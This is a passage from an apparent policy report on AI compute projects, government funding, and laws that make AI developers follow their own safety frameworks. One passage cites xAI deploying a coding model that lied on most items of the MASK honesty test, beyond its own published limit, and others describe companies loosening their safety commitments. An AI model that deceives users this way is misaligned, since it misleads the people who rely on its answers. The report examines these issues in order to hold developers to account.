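Local permits and opposition to the site's use of water and gas explain the delay better than a general shortage of gas. The site's borrowing makes the delay more costly, but there is no evidence that lenders caused it. Competition may have encouraged the partners to commit billions before they had secured every permit, though nothing in the dispute links that decision to a particular rival.

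### Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton

Microsoft's UK pledge is smaller, but its outcome is clearer. On 16 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Microsoft pledged to invest $30 billion in the UK. The plan included a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. Nscale would build the data centre, and Microsoft would be its main tenant. The site would use 50 MW at first and could expand to 90 MW.

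Nscale planned to open the site by the end of 2026, then moved the date to 2027. Grid officials reportedly told Nscale that they didn't expect to supply electricity until the 2030s. Nscale discussed on-site fuel cells with Bloom Energy, which is supplying Project Jupiter. In October 2026, The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had terminated the contract.

Microsoft gave no reason, and neither company has directly blamed the power supply. But Nscale told Reuters that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue" wouldn't affect its other contracts, which strongly suggests that power was involved. The timing also makes power the most plausible explanation, since a customer expecting to run new chips in 2027 had little reason to wait until the 2030s for electricity.

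The shortage was real but probably not sudden, since long waits for grid connections were already common in Europe's main data-centre hubs. The local council granted planning permission only in mid-2026, after a minister had urged approval, so the first opening date had left very little time for construction. The supercomputer was announced for a state visit without planning permission or a timely power connection, so the promise looks partly unrealistic from the start.

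Microsoft's commitment to Loughton counts as "abandoned". Nscale's own plan counts as "late", because Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power. Nobody has shown that Microsoft moved the 23,040 chips to another site or that a rival took its place. Microsoft's wider pledge is "pending", because it could still spend the full $30 billion in Britain. Nscale's prospectus still lists Microsoft among its expected major customers.

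Competition explains little about the withdrawal. Google's agreement with Nscale in west London suggests that companies still wanted British capacity. Rivals sought space at Abilene despite a wait of about a year for power. But the wait at Loughton could last several years, long enough for Nvidia to release several generations of chips newer than those planned.

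## What budgets and laws show about governments' promises

Like AI developers, governments promise compute and safety work, but they also publish budgets, answer to auditors and can write a promise into law. A British minister's announcement does not provide money by itself. The Treasury must allocate funds to a department, and the department must approve a business case, before officials can sign contracts and spend the money.

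### Britain's exascale computer

In March 2023, the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced about £900 million for an exascale computer and for the AI Research Resource, a separate programme that gives researchers computing power for AI. An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, about 50 times as many as Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh. That October, the government chose Edinburgh as the site for the new machine. *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*, from EPCC, the university centre that would run it, gives 2025 as the start of installation.

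Labour won power in July 2024 and shelved £1.3 billion of technology funding on 2 August. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing to house the computer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh’s vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

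Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, denied that he had cut anything. In Times Higher Education's *Kyle*, he calls the national supercomputer project "unfunded, uncosted" and says the Treasury had never allocated money to it. His Conservative opponent, Alan Mak, told the Commons in May 2025 that the previous government had fully funded it. Kyle replied that the "money never existed", according to PublicTechnology's *Money for new national supercomputer never existed, minister says* (2025).

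The records support Kyle on the narrow question of money. Before the election, someone in Parliament asked how much of the £900 million the government had allocated to the exascale computer. The reply, republished on the site Parallel Parliament, restated the overall promise and put off further details of the project. But "did not exist" is an overstatement. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal that the science department (DSIT) and the research funder UKRI had developed, and attributes its cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". The Conservatives seem to have promised the machine before setting aside the money, and Labour then chose not to fund it.

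Ten months later, in June 2025, the Labour government found most of the money, promising up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. DSIT's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* did not specify the machine's size, which would depend partly on value for money. The sum covers construction, five years of operation and a reserve for unexpected costs.

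Construction of the building began in June 2026, and the minister for AI signed the last beam of its frame in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The computer itself is at an earlier stage. EPCC (2026) says in its autumn newsletter that the search for a supplier started at the end of July, that it expects a winner in early 2027, and that the service should open in the first quarter of 2028.

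The new machine will therefore start at least two years after the original installation date. The cancellation explains only part of this delay, because after ten months without a project, officials took another 13 months to open the competition for suppliers. Conservative governments had also been slow. They commissioned an earlier business case for an exascale machine but did not approve it, and although a 2021 review called for a long-term computing plan, there was none until July 2025.

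The computer may not reach exascale, which is a billion billion calculations a second. EPCC promises at least that speed in *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), but the National Audit Office expects it only in the best case. The auditors' caution seems wiser, because EPCC made its claim a month before the search for a supplier began. The project is later than promised in 2023 and may also be scaled back.

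Delay matters more for a supercomputer than for most public buildings, because a supercomputer usually needs replacing after about five years and rivals overtake it in the meantime. ARCHER2 ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in 2021 and has since fallen to 88th. If it had opened 18 months earlier, as planned, it would have ranked 13th. UKRI also planned to close it in November 2026, about 13 months before its successor starts. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, calls that decision inexplicable. UKRI thinks it can limit the harm by funding some smaller systems and giving ARCHER2's users priority on them.

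The University of Edinburgh had already paid for a 30 MW grid connection, which the National Audit Office says the new machine needed to start in 2027. Edinburgh had the site and the electricity but lacked the money. Many private developers have had the opposite problem, and power constraints probably stopped Microsoft's project at Loughton.

### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource fared differently under the same change of government because part of its money was already in place. Labour dropped the £500 million it considered unfunded and kept the other £300 million. In June 2026, DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, told Parliament that the programme had over £1 billion for the current spending period, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

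| Programme | Promise | Money allocated | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale computer, 2023 plan | About £800m | None that Kyle could find | Abandoned in August 2024 |
| National supercomputer, 2025 plan | Up to £750m | £750m | Building under way, supplier not yet chosen |
| AI Research Resource, Conservative plans | £800m | £300m | £500m abandoned, the rest kept |
| AI Research Resource, Labour plan | At least 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Over £1bn for this spending period | Pending |

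The Conservatives planned to spend £1.6 billion on the two programmes and had allocated £300 million of it, or 19%, when Labour took over. Labour kept all of the allocated money. An allocation is only permission to spend, so the table doesn't show how much computing power researchers have received.

Labour's target for 2030 sounds enormous, but it requires capacity to grow by about 82% a year for five years:

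1.82^5 ≈ 20

A company that doubled its compute every year would have 32 times as much after the same five years, so Britain could keep its promise in full and still fall further behind frontier developers.

The programme also has a new purpose. Mian said that officials would once have bought whichever chips seemed fastest, probably from one or two American companies. They now want a system that can also use chips from British start-ups, which would give those companies their first large customer. This change doesn't cut the budget, but researchers would get less computing power for the same money if the British chips turn out to be slower or more expensive.

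### Whether rivalry made governments cut or spend

One argument for the exascale computer was that the UK might fall behind other countries without it. UKRI knew around 2021 that other countries were developing such machines, and a 2023 review recommended starting at once because the United States and China already had them. The government still cancelled the project, and a tight budget and new ministers explain that decision much better than competition does.

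Competition appears to have made a related promise more secure. Experts had warned of a "closing window of opportunity" in quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to work on problems that are very hard for ordinary computers. Officials let some work on a National Quantum Computing Centre start early, and in July 2025 the Treasury approved at least £287 million for it over ten years. Only one other DSIT programme had a budget extending beyond the current spending period. The centre still struggled to recruit, partly because companies wanted the same people and partly because its parent body froze hiring for a year.

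British research projects also fail when they aren't part of an international race. UKRI spent £46 million of a £49 million budget on upgrading a research aircraft, then decided to retire it, partly because keeping it would have meant large cuts to other research. Of 24 large projects under way in December 2025, 14 were expected to achieve their goals without any major threat to delivery. These cases are a useful baseline for the exascale computer because a government could abandon either kind of project to save money.

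### Safety institutes with new names and duties

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. This changed the institute's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the institute had more or less money for its remaining work.

According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute again, this time to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government.

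The move could bring the institute closer to the prime minister's decisions, but it could also drive staff away. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave after random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up, and that lost productivity costs far more. Checking whether Hogarth's fear came true would require comparing the number of technical staff before and after July and counting how many experienced people had left.

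In October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. That would add £40 million a year if the money has to last three years, but only £24 million a year if it has to last five.

The announcement followed months of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so new evidence about risk is the most likely reason for the increase. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presents the wider package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, so Britain's spending on safety grew alongside rivalry and concern about foreign technology.

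*Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for more money for the institute, puts the whole security package at over £415 million. That includes £165 million for work on biological threats, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. The credits are worth more on paper than the public money, although they probably cost the companies less than their stated value. They also make the government partly dependent on two companies whose models its own institute tests.

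The American institute's new purpose refers to rivals much more directly. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to arrange voluntary tests with industry, assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and oppose foreign regulation that burdens American companies. This shows that competition influenced the centre's purpose, but not that its resources fell. A cut would appear in its yearly funding and staff numbers, excluding staff who moved to the new duties.

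### Rules withdrawn or postponed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed an order that made American dominance in AI official policy.

That stated aim is evidence of competitive pressure, but the change of leadership explains the timing better. Months earlier, Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump acted a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, so that alarm can't have caused the decision. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' executive orders, which made this promise easy to abandon.

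The European Union's duties for high-risk AI had a firmer legal basis because they were part of the AI Act of 2024, but lawmakers postponed them before they took effect. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission explained the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The standards were indeed badly behind schedule, but the Commission included the delay in a package meant to make Europe more competitive, when its leaders were openly worried about falling behind the United States and China.

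The Commission first proposed that the duties should start once the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers fixed those dates instead, which gave companies certainty but meant the duties would not start sooner if the standards were ready early. The late standards are enough to explain why the EU needed a delay, though rivalry probably made it easier to accept. Like Anthropic's pause pledge, these duties were rewritten before they became binding. They mostly concern how organisations use AI, so the postponement is weak evidence about safety at frontier developers.

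### Making companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns part of a company's voluntary safety policy into a legal duty by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027, and the EU's code of practice does so for companies that sign it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors these policies, accepts that the laws create consequences for violations. The group objects that companies still decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance.

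The order of events matters a great deal under such a law. Suppose that a developer's published framework requires an outside test before every release, and the company wants to release a model on 10 March without one. Under California's thirty-day rule for publishing material changes, the likely results are:

| What the company does | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Releases the model and leaves the framework alone | Breach |
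| Releases the model, then deletes the requirement on 20 March | Still a breach, because the requirement applied on 10 March |
| Deletes the requirement and publishes the change on 5 March, then releases the model | No breach of the framework |
| Adopts the change on 5 March, releases the model, and publishes the change on 1 April | Unclear: the company met the deadline, but the public text still required a test on release day |

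California's law therefore penalizes a company that breaks a promise and then changes it, but not one that changes the promise before breaking it. The company must give a reason for the change, which may embarrass it, but the state doesn't have to find the reason convincing. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest explanation could be illegal even if the change was not.

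Anthropic didn't need to rely on this freedom when it dropped its pause pledge. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If that is right, California could never have enforced the pledge that Anthropic removed in February.

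Any law of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may publish an ambitious goal if missing it would only be embarrassing, but not if missing it could lead to a lawsuit. In Han and colleagues' model, everyone who pledges makes the same promise, so a penalty can only strengthen that promise. Under SB 53, however, each company writes its own, and a stronger penalty may lead it to write a weaker promise.

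### Disputes that a court could face

Gallagher describes three incidents that show how hard it might be to prove a breach. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both thought the wording was clear.

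Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google's additional tests may have satisfied the promise, but outsiders couldn't check them.

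xAI's rule was much more precise. In August 2025, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This looks like the clearest breach of the three, but it happened four months before SB 53 took effect.

A numerical limit was therefore the easiest promise to check, but it still led to an argument about which models it covered. Gallagher mentions no penalty in any of the three cases and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a more serious attempt to hold a developer to account, but it concerns incidents with OpenAI's models and doesn't test whether a company can escape a duty by rewriting its framework.

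### Whether the penalties are large enough

SB 53 allows a maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, which was then close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company earned $1 million in about 26 minutes:

$20 billion / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ $38,000 a minute

A week's revenue would be about $384 million. If an illegal release one week early raised that week's revenue by only 1%, the company would gain $3.8 million, so the breach would still be profitable even if a fine were certain. Several violations could multiply the fine. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents and frighten customers, which may deter a large developer more than the fine does.

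The EU's AI Act is more demanding on paper. It lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and mitigate serious risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. They can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, but a signatory that deleted a safeguard from its framework would still have to meet these duties. European law could therefore restrain a company that rewrites its promise in advance, if the AI Office is willing to judge whether the remaining safeguards are good enough.

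Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends California's lighter approach. He argues that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose the best standards, and that technical experts should lead. The Midas Project agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical rules but doesn't want companies to write them either. It points to financial accounting, where a federal regulator oversees an expert nonprofit that sets the standards. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set goals and license private bodies to work out how companies should meet them.

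In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. If Congress did this, companies might no longer have a legal duty in California and New York to follow their safety frameworks, and the main federal substitute would be the voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September.

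The White House accord has no penalties, but it may have some influence, since OpenAI cited it when it brought in outside evaluators in November. But Altman had already promised to admit evaluators, so OpenAI might well have done so without the accord.
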